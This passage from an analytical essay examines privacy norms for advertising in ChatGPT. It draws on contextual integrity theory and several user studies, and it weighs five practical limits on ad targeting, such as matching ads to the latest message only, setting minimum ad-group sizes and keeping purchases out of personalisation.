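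Under the theory, a flow that breaks expectations may still be acceptable, depending on everyone's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Ads help pay for free access to ChatGPT, which matters to people who can't afford a subscription. But just as patients who don't trust their doctor may lie or stay away, people who see ads based on their worries may tell a chatbot less and get worse answers. Hitzig believes users were so candid partly because they thought the chatbot had no hidden agenda. It isn't known whether the ads have made them more guarded.

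In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the American law professor Diamantis argues that the theory leaves too much open to be safe in court. A judge would have to choose the right comparison and then weigh the values, and companies can afford better lawyers and more cases than individuals can. The argument applies to chatbots, since OpenAI would compare ChatGPT to a shop assistant, the user would compare it to a counsellor, and both comparisons would have some merit.

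Diamantis offers no better theory and acknowledges that the others may be worse. The objection is strong against using contextual integrity as a legal test, but weaker against using it to identify which changes in an information flow might bother people and then asking them.

### What users expect

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draw inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 American users, who then rated 215 of the inferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users' average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using an inference to improve later conversations, but 2.58 with advertisers using it to show relevant ads. For inferences about relationships, comfort with advertisers' use fell to 2.09.

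Users were much less comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising (average comfort 1.74) than with those they found intrusive but not surprising (3.17). They also objected when the use of something they had typed didn't match their reason for typing it, and some wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task ended. These results favour a narrow window, because an ad based on a remark from last week is more likely to surprise people than one based on the question they have just asked.

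The study can't settle the matter, though. It was small, and its questions were about advertisers using the inferences, whereas OpenAI says it picks the ads itself and keeps users' chats from advertisers. Some of the discomfort may have been about outsiders using the inferences rather than about the ads.

A larger experiment seems at first to contradict it. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each, in which another organisation received their conversations. People found this more appropriate if they had been asked for consent, or if the conversations were anonymous or had identifying details removed. The purpose of the sharing made no detectable difference, and people rated sharing for personalised ads about as appropriate as sharing to improve AI products.

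But people disliked nearly all of the scenarios, rating them 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness on average. Even consent changed the ratings by only about four points. Every scenario involved sharing conversations with another organisation, so both studies may simply show that people object when their conversations leave the company. People were close to neutral, at 46.9 out of 100, on a separate question about whether they would let their chat history be used to improve product recommendations.

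Research on ordinary web ads suggests that OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers addresses only part of the privacy problem. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in AdTech and Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations* (Jerath and Michelozzi, 2024) describes an experiment by Kinshuk Jerath and Klaus Miller in which people rated how much different kinds of advertising violated their privacy. Behavioural ads felt only slightly less intrusive when the data never left the person's own device. Ads based only on the page's content felt much less intrusive, and people only mildly preferred having no ads at all.

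In *No Cookies For You!*, Martin, Nissenbaum and Shmatikov (2025) reached a similar conclusion from their own scenario studies. They found that limiting other companies' access to data, or using inferences in place of raw data, does not meet people's privacy expectations. If chatbot users feel the same way, they will care how personal the ads are even when no advertiser sees the chat.

Two other studies concern ads placed inside a chatbot's answers, a practice OpenAI says it doesn't use. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% considered such ads unacceptable and 4.2% considered them acceptable. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which people often missed personalised ads inside answers, but trusted the chatbot less once they were told about them. We can't infer much from either result about separate, labelled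 ads.

Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the used-car thread with a car ad based on the last message, a loan ad based on the rest of the thread and a stroller ad based on an older thread, and telling them what each ad was based on. If people disliked the loan ad about as much as the stroller ad, OpenAI's line would be in the wrong place.

### Five practical limits

A company could also change how the ads work, whatever it calls them. Each of these five limits prevents one kind of information leak but still allows another.

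| Limit | What it would stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Match ads to the latest message only | Ads that combine facts from across a thread | Sensitive facts in the latest message |
| Match ads to a short list of broad topics | Ads aimed at a person's circumstances | Topics that are revealing in themselves |
| Set a minimum size for ad groups | Ads aimed at one person or a handful of people | Guesses about traits that many people share |
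| Remove ad group labels from links | Labels that file a customer under a need | Landing pages that reveal the same need |
| Keep purchases out of personalisation | Purchases that affect the buyer's later ads | Measurement, and patterns learned from everyone's purchases |

**Latest message only.** Matching ads to just the latest message can clearly make money, since search engines have sold ads against single queries for more than two decades. A chatbot company may lose only a modest amount of income by doing the same. In the earlier auction example, the used-car marketplace would beat the car-loan company, because the system couldn't use the three-day week. If the chance of a click is proportional to relevance, OpenAI's income each time it shows the ad is proportional to the runner-up's result. That result would be 2.50 instead of 2.70, a loss of about 7%, though these numbers are invented.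 No public test seems to compare the two methods in a working chatbot.

A chatbot could match ads only to broad topics. Google tried something similar on the web with a system called Topics, in which the browser matched the sites a person visited to categories such as "Sports" and shared only the most frequent ones with advertisers. A chatbot could label the used-car thread "cars" and show the ad system nothing else, and its list of topics could leave out pregnancy and debt. Advertisers would lose most of the benefit of context hints, since "beginners training for their first 5K" would become "running".

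According to AdExchanger's *No Shade But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox*, the Google project that included Topics produced disappointing results on the web despite a lot of engineering work, and Google retired Topics in 2025. A chatbot might do better because its user has just asked about something, whereas Topics had to guess people's interests from their earlier browsing.

**Minimum sizes.** OpenAI could set a minimum size for ad groups, as it already does for customer lists. This would make it harder to single someone out, though advertisers could get round Facebook's much lower minimum. A minimum would do little about the dealer's "expecting" label. If three-quarters of the people who click on an ad are expecting a baby, a visitor who clicked on it is just as likely to be expecting whether 400 people clicked or 40,000. The rule would mainly hurt small businesses. If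 OpenAI required 1,000 clicks before it showed separate results for an ad group, a local plumber who got 40 clicks a month would wait more than two years.

OpenAI could remove ad group labels from links, so that advertisers see that a visitor came from ChatGPT but not from which ad group. Advertisers would have to rely on OpenAI's totals to learn which groups lead to sales, and many already hold back spending because they can't measure results well enough. They could also get around the rule by giving each ad group its own landing page, so OpenAI would have to restrict those as well. The nearest precedent is Google's removal of search terms from the web addresses it passed to advertisers, which it did without seriously harming search advertising. No chatbot company seems to have tried removing group labels.

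**Keeping purchases out of personalisation** would be the easiest limit to introduce, because advertisers can already exclude their reports and OpenAI would only have to change the default. OpenAI could still count sales. According to Parham's *The Meanings and Mechanisms of Privacy Preserving*, Google, Apple, and Meta together with Mozilla have all planned ways to measure ads with less personal data.

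Nobody outside OpenAI knows what this would cost, and estimates for web advertising vary widely. Shek cites a study in which a tracking cookie raised websites' ad revenue by only about 4%, and others in which removing tracking cut revenue by 6% to more than 50%. OpenAI has been running ads without personalisation in the EU since August, so it should have better figures, but it doesn't seem to have published any.

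A company that adopted these limits voluntarily would face pressure to loosen them. In April 2026 OpenAI began selling ads by the click, which lets advertisers compare ChatGPT directly with Google and Meta. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, predicts that if ChatGPT's ads do worse than those companies' ads, OpenAI will have to change its products until the ads do better. Hitzig expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubts that later ones will, noting that Facebook promised users a vote on policy changes and later dropped the votes. OpenAI has already relaxed one rule, its default block on ads when people seek medical, legal or financial advice.
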